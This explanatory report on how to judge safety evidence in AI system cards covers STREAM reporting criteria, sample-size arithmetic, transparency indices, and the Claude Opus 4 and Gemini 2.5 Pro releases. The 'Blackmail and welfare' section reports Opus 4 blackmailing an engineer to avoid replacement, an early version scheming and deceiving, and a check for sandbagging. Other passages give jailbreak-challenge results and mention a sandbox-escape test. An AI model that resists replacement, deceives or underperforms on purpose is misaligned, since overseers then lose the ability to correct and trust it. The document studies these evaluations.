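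5. Find the comparison group and any threshold stated in advance. Google DeepMind's chart for Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added the scores of human experts. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, although on the virology test the experts had taken a harder version. The original chart showed a model somewhat better than its predecessors. With the experts included, it showed one at about expert level, and a claim of low risk then needs a good deal more explaining. As for thresholds, one that the developer chose after seeing the score is worth much less than one it chose before.

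6. Ask what result would have led to the opposite conclusion. An easy test is useful for ruling a danger out, since a model that fails it is probably weak, but passing it proves little. In another of STREAM's invented examples, novices score 60% on a multiple-choice laboratory test. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill, while one that scores above 60% needs more testing. If no score would have changed the developer's mind, the test didn't support the claim, however many pages it fills.

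7. Note who ran the test and what access they had. A developer has an obvious interest in the results of its own tests. It may also be paying the outside testers, or may have given them only a few days with the public version of the model.

### What STREAM requires

Readers often cannot complete these steps because the developer has left out information they need. STREAM lists what a developer would have to publish to prevent this. McCaslin and colleagues, at organisations including METR, SecureBio and the policy institute GovAI, wrote it and revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. Trials with human participants and open-ended attempts to misuse a model need additional rules.

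STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories:

| Category | Criteria | What the developer must report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test concerns, the scores that would count for or against it, and a sample question |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of the questions, where the answer key came from, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
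| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, the active safeguards and the methods for bringing out full ability |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, the margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Human scores and how the testers found and tested those people, or a reason for leaving them out and another comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and its effect on decisions, what would have changed it, expected progress, time for review, and disagreements |

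Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so a single test faces 23 at most.

Each criterion has a minimum set of information that the developer must report and further information for full credit. For human experts, the minimum is their number and qualifications, and the further information is how the developer recruited them. A developer gets no points if any of the minimum is missing, half a point for partial compliance if it reports the whole minimum, and a full point if it also reports all or most of the rest. The information must be in the system card itself, so human scores that appear only in the paper that introduced the benchmark don't count.

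A developer can leave out dangerous details without losing credit if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that party's statement about them. This answers much of the argument from secrecy, because the details stay protected and readers don't have to rely on the developer's word alone.

The interpretation criteria, which deal with the release decision, require the developer at minimum to state what it concluded about the model's ability and risk, and how that affected its actions, for instance which safeguards it decided were necessary. For full credit, it must also explain how much each test contributed and what other evidence mattered. A separate criterion requires the developer to state what evidence would have changed its conclusion. For full credit on that criterion, it must also disclose whether it registered this beforehand. In the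 sample answer, a developer tells the British and American AI institutes before testing that meeting any three of five conditions would move the model up a risk level. One condition is that the model improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.

With an answer like that, a reader could have settled whether the 15-day estimate in the Mythos 5.2 card supported the release.

The developer must also report how long its safety staff had to consider the results before release, and whether they disagreed. In STREAM's example, three of eight team members dissent, and the developer describes each objection and who reviewed it. No law or company policy described so far requires such candid public disclosure.

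According to McCaslin and colleagues, a report must meet every applicable STREAM criterion to allow independent scrutiny. They also say that STREAM grades only the reporting. A developer could therefore get full marks for perfectly describing a very poor test, though readers would then be able to see the test's flaws.

### Three published reports against the standard

In October 2025 Reed and colleagues assessed three reports from that spring against the STREAM standard: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two authors independently marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Only one author initially marked the Gemini report. All three authors then met to resolve disagreements, by majority vote if necessary, and sent the results to the companies for comment. All three had helped to write STREAM,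 so they were applying their own standard, but they published their reasons.

Taken together, the reports did fairly well. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partially met by at least one test, and eight were fully met by at least one. Individual tests did much worse. OpenAI at least partially met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one laboratory test of o3 but 8 of 22 for its long-form questions on biological threats. Anthropic's best-reported test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. Each developer could have improved its report considerably by adopting the other two's reporting practices. Only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its virology test, for example, but it left out the human scores that OpenAI and Anthropic reported.

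None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria. The most important omissions were sample questions, full details of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, but didn't explain what combination of results would change its overall finding. OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally. Reed and colleagues accept that a company may prefer a holistic judgement to a fixed formula, but suggest that it could still register in advance a set of results that would indicate higher risk, and revise the set later if necessary. This seems reasonable, since it would take the developer little effort and wouldn't bind it to anything.

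The lack of sample questions matters most for private tests. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on 33 unpublished questions about biological weapons. A reader of the card can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a difficult procedure, and the same score would mean very different things depending on which it was. One sample question, with the pathogen's name blacked out, would have helped.

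The format of a test can also hide a real difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that asked for one correct answer from a list. The test's designers at SecureBio later recommended a harder format, in which the model must pick out every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Anyone who took the equal scores on the first version to mean that o3 was no better at virology would have been wrong, though OpenAI could not have followed a recommendation made after its report.

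The comparison covers one area of risk and one kind of test in three reports, which were already among the most detailed of their time. The authors' impression was that reporting had been getting more detailed. In a survey of eight companies from late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no mention of cybersecurity tests for the flagship models of DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

### The arithmetic of small tests

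Developers sometimes report that a safeguard never failed in testing. How reassuring this is depends on the number of trials. Suppose the safeguard really fails at a rate *p*, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance equal to 5%:

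(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If testers see no failures in 300 trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were any higher, they would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure. With 30 trials the bound is about 10%, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 would require 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in *n* trials raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% for 300 trials.

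A reader should check whether a failure rate is per attempt or per determined attacker. At 1% per attempt, a million harmful requests would produce 10,000 failures, and an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

The bound also assumes that the trials are independent. If testers wrote 30 prompts and ran each one ten times, they have 300 results, but the model may respond to each prompt in much the same way every time. In the worst case *n* is only 30, and the upper bound is 10% instead of 1%. The bound does not cover requests unlike the ones in the test, which an attacker will be looking for.

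Scores close to a threshold cause a similar problem. STREAM's invented model scored 63.7% with its strongest elicitation, with a 95% interval from 58.9% to 68.5%. Another example in STREAM describes a panel of biosecurity experts who agree that any score over 65% would be highly concerning. A developer could truthfully report that the invented model scored below 65%, but a model whose true score was exactly 65% would still score 63.7% or less about three times in ten on a test this imprecise. The model would have had to score about 60% or lower for the whole interval to lie below the threshold.

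The result doesn't show that the model is *above* the threshold either. What the developer should do next depends on its rule. If the developer has to treat a model as dangerous whenever it can't rule the danger out, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex and hacking, then 63.7% counts as above the threshold.

Many cards give no interval, but a reader can estimate one from the number of questions. On a 33-question test, a score of 50% has a 95% interval of about 17 points in either direction. If the developer does give an interval, the reader can check what varied. Running the same questions ten times measures how much the model's answers vary from run to run, but not how much the score would change with different questions. No interval accounts for weak elicitation, which made a 16-point difference in the STREAM example, more than three times the margin of error.

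The test of how often Mythos 5.2 went outside its sandbox was large enough to give a margin of error of less than one percentage point, but adding more scenarios of the same kind wouldn't show whether the model behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect it's being tested.

### Who ran the test, and who else got the same result

STREAM has little to say about the people who run a test. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, proposed that every evaluation report should cover six things:

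- who the evaluators are, including their expertise and background;
- what they evaluated, and what later changes would make the results out of date;
- how they did it;
- what access, time, money and computing power they had;
- how the developer chose them and who paid them;
- who reviewed the work and how others can get errors corrected.

Throughout, the evaluators should also give their reasons, assumptions and limitations.

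Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and what the evaluators had tested (1.25), and lowest on access (0.35) and how evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15). Seventeen of the 20 disclosed nothing about selection and pay, and none described access fully. Reports by outside evaluators didn't reliably score higher than those by developers. One report by a UK government institute scored zero for the evaluators' identity, for access, and for selection and pay.

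Because of these gaps, "independently tested" means less than it sounds. If an evaluator finds nothing wrong, that is little evidence of safety when it had only a week, the public version of the model and a contract it hopes to renew. The same result after three months with full access and no financial tie is much stronger evidence. Most of these reports didn't give readers enough information to tell which kind of evaluation took place.

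A different check is whether anyone else has obtained the same score. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a public tool that combines about 100,000 reported results for 5,816 models. It traces each score to the exact part of the benchmark it came from. A headline score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on the mathematics benchmark MATH, for example, turns out to be its accuracy on the advanced portion of a version called MATH-500. For each result, the tool also displays four signals:

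- whether the settings needed to reproduce it are available;
- how complete the documentation is;
- whether the developer or someone else reported it;
- whether it is comparable with other reports of the same score.

The tool is most useful for what it shows about published scores in general, most of which are unrelated to safety. Of the results Ghosh and colleagues examined, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. When several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold about half the time. An outside reader therefore has reason to doubt a developer's figure that nobody has repeated, however precisely it is stated.

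### What each kind of claim would need

Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to require reproducible evidence for safety claims about frontier models. They argue that the field has its standards upside down. Researchers release the code and data behind routine results, while the claims with the largest consequences often come with a summary and no way to check it. Their proposal would bind the authors of conference papers, not developers publishing system cards, but it gives readers a useful list of what to look for:

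| Type of claim | What the authors would have to supply | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses harmful requests | The prompts, the judging procedure, the scoring rules and the exact model version | The prompts, the instructions to raters and the reason for the threshold |
| Training made the model behave better | The training settings, the model that scored answers during training, the evaluation process and the original model for comparison | The scoring model and the evaluation process |
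| Outside attackers found no serious help with weapons | The test protocol, what counted as serious help and why, and the scope of the test | The protocol and the reason for the threshold |
| The model resists jailbreaks | The jailbreaks, the written principles used in training, the scoring rules and the version tested | The jailbreaks and the scoring rules |
| The model poses a low overall risk | The scope, the method, the raters' qualifications and the scoring criteria | A clear method and any independent access |

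Authors would list every safety claim in the paper, with its scope, evidence and main uncertainties, and choose one of three levels of disclosure for each. If they release everything needed to rerun a test, the claim gets full support. If release would be dangerous, a confidential panel or approved auditors can examine the material instead, and the claim gets strong but qualified support. If even confidential review is impossible, the authors can mention the result only as background, not to argue that a model is below a threshold or that a release was justified.

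That last restriction is harsh. Vishwarupe and colleagues give live tests of whether a model helps with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons as an example of material too sensitive even for confidential review, and such a test may be the best evidence anyone has. Still, a reader who can't examine the test, and doesn't know anyone who has, must take the developer's word for it. In practice, the rule would push developers to find at least one reviewer with the necessary clearance, such as a government institute.

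### Ranking the evidence

Evidence in system cards can be put in order by how far an outsider can check it.

1. A reproducible test. The developer has published the questions, prompts, settings and scoring rules, and others can run the test themselves. Even then, the public can usually run it only on the version with safeguards.

2. An independent test with disclosed terms. Readers rely on the testers' skill and honesty, but know who they were, who paid them and what access they had.

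3. An internal test with a described method. Nobody outside can repeat it exactly, but experts can look for faults in the design. OpenAI's laboratory test for o3 is an example. The company had changed a published multiple-choice test into an open-ended one, and it explained the change clearly.

4. A bare internal figure. A score on a private test with no sample question, method or comparison gives an outsider almost nothing to examine.

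5. An unexplained judgement. Meta stated that it had assessed whether Llama 4 could help people carry out attacks with chemical or biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute found that it had disclosed neither the scope nor the method, and hadn't placed the model in any risk category.

A conclusion ranks no higher than the weakest step it depends on. Developers often publish a carefully documented score and then conclude that the model is below a threshold, without explaining how the score supports that conclusion. The score may belong near the top of the list, but the release depends on the conclusion, which is an unexplained judgement.

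The ranking orders evidence by how easily a reader can check it, not by how good it is. A graduate-level science exam is easy to reproduce but may have no bearing on whether a model can help build a weapon. A biologist with security clearance may correctly judge a model harmless for reasons she can't publish, and some of the best tests have to stay private. Evidence low on the list may therefore be sound, but outsiders can't tell whether it is or whether the conclusion merely suits the developer.

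Readers have good reason to believe a statement that counts against the developer, even without seeing any records. For example, OpenAI weakened its own case when it admitted that it monitored internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex only after the fact. A claim that makes a release easier to justify needs stronger support.

### What the transparency indices measure

Two well-known indices grade AI companies. Neither tests whether a company releases its models responsibly, although people sometimes cite a good grade as evidence that it does.

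The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their models and how they build them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025) reports an average score of 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in the first edition in 2023. Companies that prepared their own reports and worked closely with the index's staff scored considerably higher, so a score partly reflects the effort a company put into the exercise. The large developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle.

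Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scores OpenAI's disclosures about o3 and o4-mini. Its first 28 indicators cover training data, computing power, energy and water. OpenAI earned one of the 28 points, for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it. A company can earn the point on its data workers' pay and conditions by disclosing that it doesn't know them. That is a sensible way to reward openness, but a release decision under a safety framework doesn't depend on any of these 28 indicators.

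Vishwarupe and colleagues point to the index's finding that no major developer adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data. The effect of an overlap depends on the test. A model that has seen the answers to a weapons quiz will look more dangerous than it is, so the developer will err on the side of caution. But a model will look safer than it is if it was trained on the same harmful requests that testers later use to check its refusals.

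The other index, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers more than disclosure. Its Summer 2026 edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. None got better than a C+ overall. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

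The grades for separate areas are more informative than the total. The highest grade any company received was a B+ for information sharing, a C+ for risk assessment and a D+ for existential safety. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. A company can therefore publish a great deal while weakening its rule for stopping a release.

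A high disclosure score shows that a developer has given readers information to assess, but it doesn't measure whether that information supports release. A developer could score well by fully describing how its model crossed a threshold and its safeguards failed, and then release the model anyway. Another might score badly despite having a sound case for release, because only a regulator has seen it. The AI Safety Index includes judgements about risk, but it grades companies rather than releases, so one grade covers both a company's best-supported release and its least-supported one.

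## Claude Opus 4: safeguards added because risk could not be ruled out

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with added safeguards because it could not rule out a biological weapons risk. OpenAI made a similar decision nine months later, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as dangerous because it couldn't show otherwise. At the time, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under ASL-3, which adds protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released alongside it, came out under the baseline, ASL-2. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and its *System Card* (2025) for the two models called the step "precautionary" and "provisional".

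### Doubt is enough for one threshold but not the other

A model reaches the ASL-3 weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The ASL-4 threshold concerns substantial help to a state weapons programme with moderate resources. Anthropic concluded that it could rule out the ASL-4 threshold for Opus 4 but not the ASL-3 threshold.

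These two determinations need very different evidence. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that, under the policy, the stronger safeguards apply until the company has determined that the model is far enough below the threshold. Doubt is therefore enough to require ASL-3. A noisy score or a worried expert can create that doubt, and a flawed test doesn't undermine the decision because it leaves the doubt unresolved.

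Opus 4 did not have ASL-4 safeguards, so Anthropic could release it only if it was confident that the model was below ASL-4. Any weakness in the tests therefore counts against the release. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 without ASL-3 safeguards, so it likewise had to be confident that Sonnet 4 was below ASL-3.

The word "precautionary" slightly understates what the policy required. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided in advance to apply ASL-3 protections to its next most advanced model, whether or not it had found them necessary. But once testing failed to show that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold, the policy no longer allowed release under ASL-2.

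### The weapons-acquisition trial

The most direct evidence about ASL-3 came from a trial with human participants. Multiple-choice tests had become a poor guide. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that models had clearly passed expert scores on most published ones. Anthropic argued that a useful test should involve people and compare the model with the easiest alternative, the internet. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and found that only Anthropic had run such a trial.

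Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic recruited the participants through two contracting firms, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved.

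| Group | Average score | Uplift over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Internet and Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70× |
| Internet and Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53× |

The earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 had given an uplift of 1.53× on the same grading scheme. Every participant in the trial made at least one critical error.

Anthropic's threat analysis had indicated that an uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5× or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53×, which would support a release under ASL-2 if the 2.8× limit were applied literally. Anthropic instead judged the result "sufficiently close" to the limit that it could not rule out ASL-3, so the decision rested on its judgement rather than on the number alone.

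That judgement was sound, because a trial this small can't distinguish an uplift of 2.53× from one of 2.8×. The uplift would have been 2.8× if the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, which would have happened if one of its nine participants had scored about 23 percentage points lower.

The trial could not have reached the upper limit of 5×, however dangerous the model was. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from the Opus 4 group would have produced an uplift of only 4×. Anthropic also gave an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, the trial could not have reached it either, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. The trial could help to rule out the danger or leave the question open, but it could not have shown by these limits that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

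### The other tests for ASL-3

Anthropic set a standard in advance for most of its other biological tests too, and the results pointed in different directions.

| Test | Standard | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring a virus, task 1 | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out, above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Acquiring a virus, task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Concern at 22.1%, the experts' average | Above | Above |
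| 33 questions on biological weapons | Concern at 27 answers as good as an expert's or better | 17 | 17 |
| Designing virus DNA that suppliers' screening would miss | Concern if one design works and evades several screening methods | Not met | Not met |
| Four sets of laboratory questions | Concern at human level on all four | Three of four | Close to human level |

Opus 4 exceeded the upper limit on the first virus task, which by Anthropic's own standard points towards the threshold. On the weapons questions it scored slightly below Sonnet 3.7's 18, although Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the models over three days and reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the acquisition process, but both models still made errors that would have stopped many real attackers.

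This evidence is enough to justify doubt about Opus 4. It gives less support to the decision on Sonnet 4, which attracted little attention. Both of Sonnet 4's scores on the virus tasks fell between 50% and 80%, a range in which the standard calls for further evaluation. Anthropic noted that the model was below the 80% limit, but ruling out a danger requires a score below 50%. The trial could have served as the further evaluation, and in it Sonnet 4 helped participants much less than Opus 4 did. But Anthropic tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that it thought was probably less capable than the released one. It planned more testing and didn't expect the results to change its conclusion.

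### Ruling out ASL-4

For ASL-4, Anthropic relied on three biological tests, and none of them involved a trial with human participants.

The first test consisted of questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and Sonnet 3.7 averaged 0.41, a difference well within the margin of error. The test had no human comparison yet and no clear passing score. Anthropic treated the result as weak evidence and warned that comparing each model with the previous one can hide the fact that a model has crossed an important threshold.

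The second was a set of six computing tasks on analysing and designing pathogens. All the models scored clearly below the lower limit on four of them. On a fifth, half the outputs from the two new models scored above that limit. Some answers were in published literature, which probably made the models look more capable than they were.

In the third test, one expert in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days with versions of Opus 4 that had no safeguards. The expert found that they provided some uplift in at least one area, but only about as much as Sonnet 3.7 did. The American and British government institutes also tested Opus 4 before release, but the card doesn't include their findings.

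Most of this evidence shows that Opus 4 resembled Sonnet 3.7, so the conclusion that Opus 4 is below ASL-4 also depends on Sonnet 3.7 having been far below it. The conclusion is still plausible, because a model whose users all made critical errors in planning a known kind of weapon seems unlikely to help a state programme much, though experts might get more out of it than novices did. But the published case for ruling out ASL-4 is thinner than the case for adding ASL-3 safeguards, even though ruling out ASL-4 required confidence and adding the safeguards required only doubt.

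The policy had another ASL-4 threshold, for models that could fully replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Opus 4 scored 0.355 on a set of research tasks, well below the limit of 0.6, and none of the four staff members who tried it thought it could replace a junior researcher. Anthropic called another set of research tests "load-bearing", stating unusually directly that a determination depended on them.

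### What the safeguards had to do

Because Anthropic never claimed that Opus 4 was far enough below ASL-3, the release depended on the safeguards being good enough. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains why they were considered adequate in much more detail than the system card does.

The main safeguard is a set of classifiers that block requests and answers useful for building a weapon. They initially covered only biological weapons, although the ASL-3 threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic ran no tests of its own in those areas and relied mainly on government partners.

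The argument needs at least four claims to be true.

1. *Attackers need long-term help.* Anthropic assumed that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It based this on consultations with biosecurity experts and kept the detailed threat models private.

2. *Universal jailbreaks are hard to find.* In a public challenge, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four answered all eight. Those four took at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. The challenge used an earlier system, and the released classifiers were smaller and tuned to block fewer legitimate requests. In an automated test, the new system blocked 98.3% of a collection of earlier attacks, compared with 93.1% for a previous version. It also blocked 99.7% of 10,000 disguised requests, but these were variations on only 25 questions.

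3. *Anthropic will find and fix jailbreaks quickly.* It pays up to $26,000 for reports of them and monitors forums and black markets. In one experiment, retraining the classifiers on variations of known attacks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Building a new classifier took under an hour, though putting it into use could take days.

4. *Attackers can't steal the weights.* Anthropic had added more than 100 security controls, such as limits on how fast data can leave its systems. The ASL-3 standard excludes state groups that specifically target the company, as well as insiders with access to the weights.

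The third claim depends heavily on the first. Anthropic expected that an effective, publicly known jailbreak would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. That would seriously hinder an attacker who needs help for months, but not one who can get a usable plan in a day. Anthropic acknowledged that a novice might write a plan quickly and then carry it out without the model. In its own trial, two days with an unprotected Opus 4 raised the average score from 25% to 63%, but every plan contained critical errors, which suggests that two days were not enough to produce a usable plan.

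Anthropic also tested whether a jailbreak would give an attacker much useful help. It compared three groups of eight novices: one had only internet access, one had an unprotected model, and one had a protected model and a working jailbreak. The jailbreak group had an extra day but still did no better than the internet group, while the group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both. This is encouraging, but the groups were small and the test used only one jailbreak. Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would weaken the model as much.

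The release also depended on how Anthropic read its standard. The policy requires safeguards that make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic interpreted this as requiring significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, and acknowledged that stricter readings were possible. The report would not have met a standard that required protection against every path. Anthropic explained its reading when it released the model, so outsiders could challenge that reading separately from the test results.

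### Blackmail and welfare

According to The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code*, the biology results got fewer headlines than a test in which Opus 4 resorted to blackmail. That test had little to do with the decision to add safeguards.

In that test, Opus 4 worked as an assistant at an invented company. It had access to emails implying that a new model would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Its instructions were to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair, and made this threat in 84% of runs even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and sharing Opus 4's values. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When other options were available, Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical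 ones, such as pleading with managers.

The blackmail rate does not meet the test for a supporting claim. The policy would have required the same safeguards whether the true rate was 10% or 100%, because its thresholds concerned a model's capabilities rather than its tendencies. The policy did require Anthropic to make a case that risks from misaligned goals were acceptably low, but only for a model that could replace an entry-level researcher, and Anthropic had found that Opus 4 could not.

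A more serious warning came from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tested an early version of Opus 4. Apollo advised against deploying that version, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often in some situations. Anthropic attributed most of this behavior to a fault it later corrected, which had made the model too willing to follow harmful instructions. It did not have Apollo repeat its tests on the final version and relied on similar tests of its own. Apollo's warning may well have mattered to the people making the decision, but the policy didn't make release depend on it either.

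One part of the alignment assessment did support the release. If the model had hidden its abilities during the weapons tests, known as sandbagging, the ASL-4 finding could have been false. Anthropic reviewed samples of the model's reasoning from those tests and found no sign of sandbagging. However, in one test on making influenza, a version without safeguards planned to give less detailed answers in about 2% of cases, apparently to avoid causing harm. This evidence is imperfect, partly because a sufficiently deceptive model could produce similar reasoning. Still, the claim that the model did not sandbag passes the falsity test, unlike the claim that it blackmails in 84% of runs.

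Anthropic also reported that determined users could still jailbreak the model, but said this wasn't critical to its commitments because those relied mainly on safeguards outside the model.

The release did not depend on the welfare assessment either. Anthropic examined the model's apparent preferences and signs of distress, and the outside group Eleos AI Research interviewed it about its possible experiences. Anthropic concluded that the model's stated conditions for consenting to deployment were "arguably fulfilled", but doubted that such methods could show much about its welfare. The policy contained no rule about welfare, so the opposite conclusion would not have required Anthropic to withhold the model.

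### The promise to define ASL-4

Perrigo wrote in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the launch was the first real test of the policy. In the policy's first version, from 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. Critics argued that Anthropic had broken this promise, because it released Opus 4 under ASL-3 while ASL-4 was unfinished. In the system card, Anthropic described its work on ASL-4 threat models as "still preliminary".

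Anthropic in effect answered that later versions of the policy had replaced the original. By the release, the policy stated which abilities would bring a model to ASL-4, but it left the safeguards for that level largely unspecified.

This answers part of the criticism. To rule out a threshold, a company needs to know where the threshold is, but it doesn't need a full description of safeguards it won't use. But the original promise also meant that Anthropic would commit to the next level's requirements before it had a model close to that level, when it had less reason to make them easy. A preliminary threat model protects less against the temptation to make them easy, and it makes the claim "we have ruled out ASL-4" less definite.

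### Later Claude releases

Anthropic's testing then shifted towards the harder task of ruling out ASL-4. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, for an August 2025 update to Opus 4, presents "ASL-4 rule-out evaluations" first in its biology results and the ASL-3 tests second. A later Anthropic card lists an ASL-4 virology trial with human participants, which the Opus 4 card did not include, as well as testing with CAISI.

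When it introduced version 3.0 of the policy in 2026, Anthropic cited the ASL-3 safeguards as evidence that such protections were feasible. By July 2026, alignment findings also appeared in the system card's section on the policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states in its summary of the policy evaluations that the company had judged the alignment risk from Claude Fable 5 to be very low and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties.

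## Gemini 2.5 Pro: evidence published after the release

Anthropic published its case for Claude Opus 4 together with the model. Two months earlier, in March, Google had let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing any safety results. Google published the results over the following months, and they were mostly reassuring. Critics objected that Google had promised to publish them sooner. Google's defence depended on whether the March launch counted as a release.

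### What readers could know, and when

*Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025) introduced the model on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental version". Developers could use it that day in Google AI Studio, and Gemini Advanced subscribers could select it in the Gemini app. The announcement gave scores in mathematics, science and coding but nothing on safety, so readers couldn't tell from it whether Google had tested the model for dangerous abilities.

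On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before releasing it, and that a safety report and model cards were "forthcoming". Readers still did not know the test results. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that Google had not published a card a week later.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model's launch. In it, Google reported that the model broke the company's content rules slightly less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and that an internal body called the Responsibility and Safety Council had made the release decisions. Google also listed tests under its Frontier Safety Framework, which defines the Critical Capability Levels, but gave no results. It said a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon".

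By 9 May, Google DeepMind had added the framework results to the card. That version corrects some earlier figures, so some of this material must have appeared between the two dates. The results show that Google placed the model below every critical level and that the model triggered one early warning, in cybersecurity.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report written in June, added scores for later versions and summaries of tests by outside groups. Those groups mainly tested a version dated 6 May, so their results can't have informed the March launch. They also didn't test the final version.

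Readers still can't tell whether Google had finished the framework tests by 25 March. In the April card, Google listed them among evaluations "held prior to release". In the May card, it dropped that phrase and added that tests of the older Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Google may therefore have relied heavily on the older model's tests when it launched 2.5. Those tests would be weak evidence for releasing a model that Google was advertising as "a new level of performance".

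### Was the March launch a release?

*Google breaks its promises*, an issue of the AI newsletter Transformer, called the launch one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and accused Google of breaking promises to the US government. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported that an AI governance expert called the April model card "meager" and "worrisome".

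British lawmakers joined the critics in August, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies had promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risk assessments, and to disclose whether outside bodies, such as government AI institutes, had taken part in the testing.

Google described the March version as experimental and said that fuller documentation would follow. Its practice was to publish one detailed technical report for each model family, after the models became generally available, and by that standard the April card was early. This practice has some merit because early versions change quickly. The technical report mentions four dated versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12 weeks, so a full report on the first would soon have been out of date. Google also withheld the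 higher rate limits needed for large-scale use until a later, paid stage.

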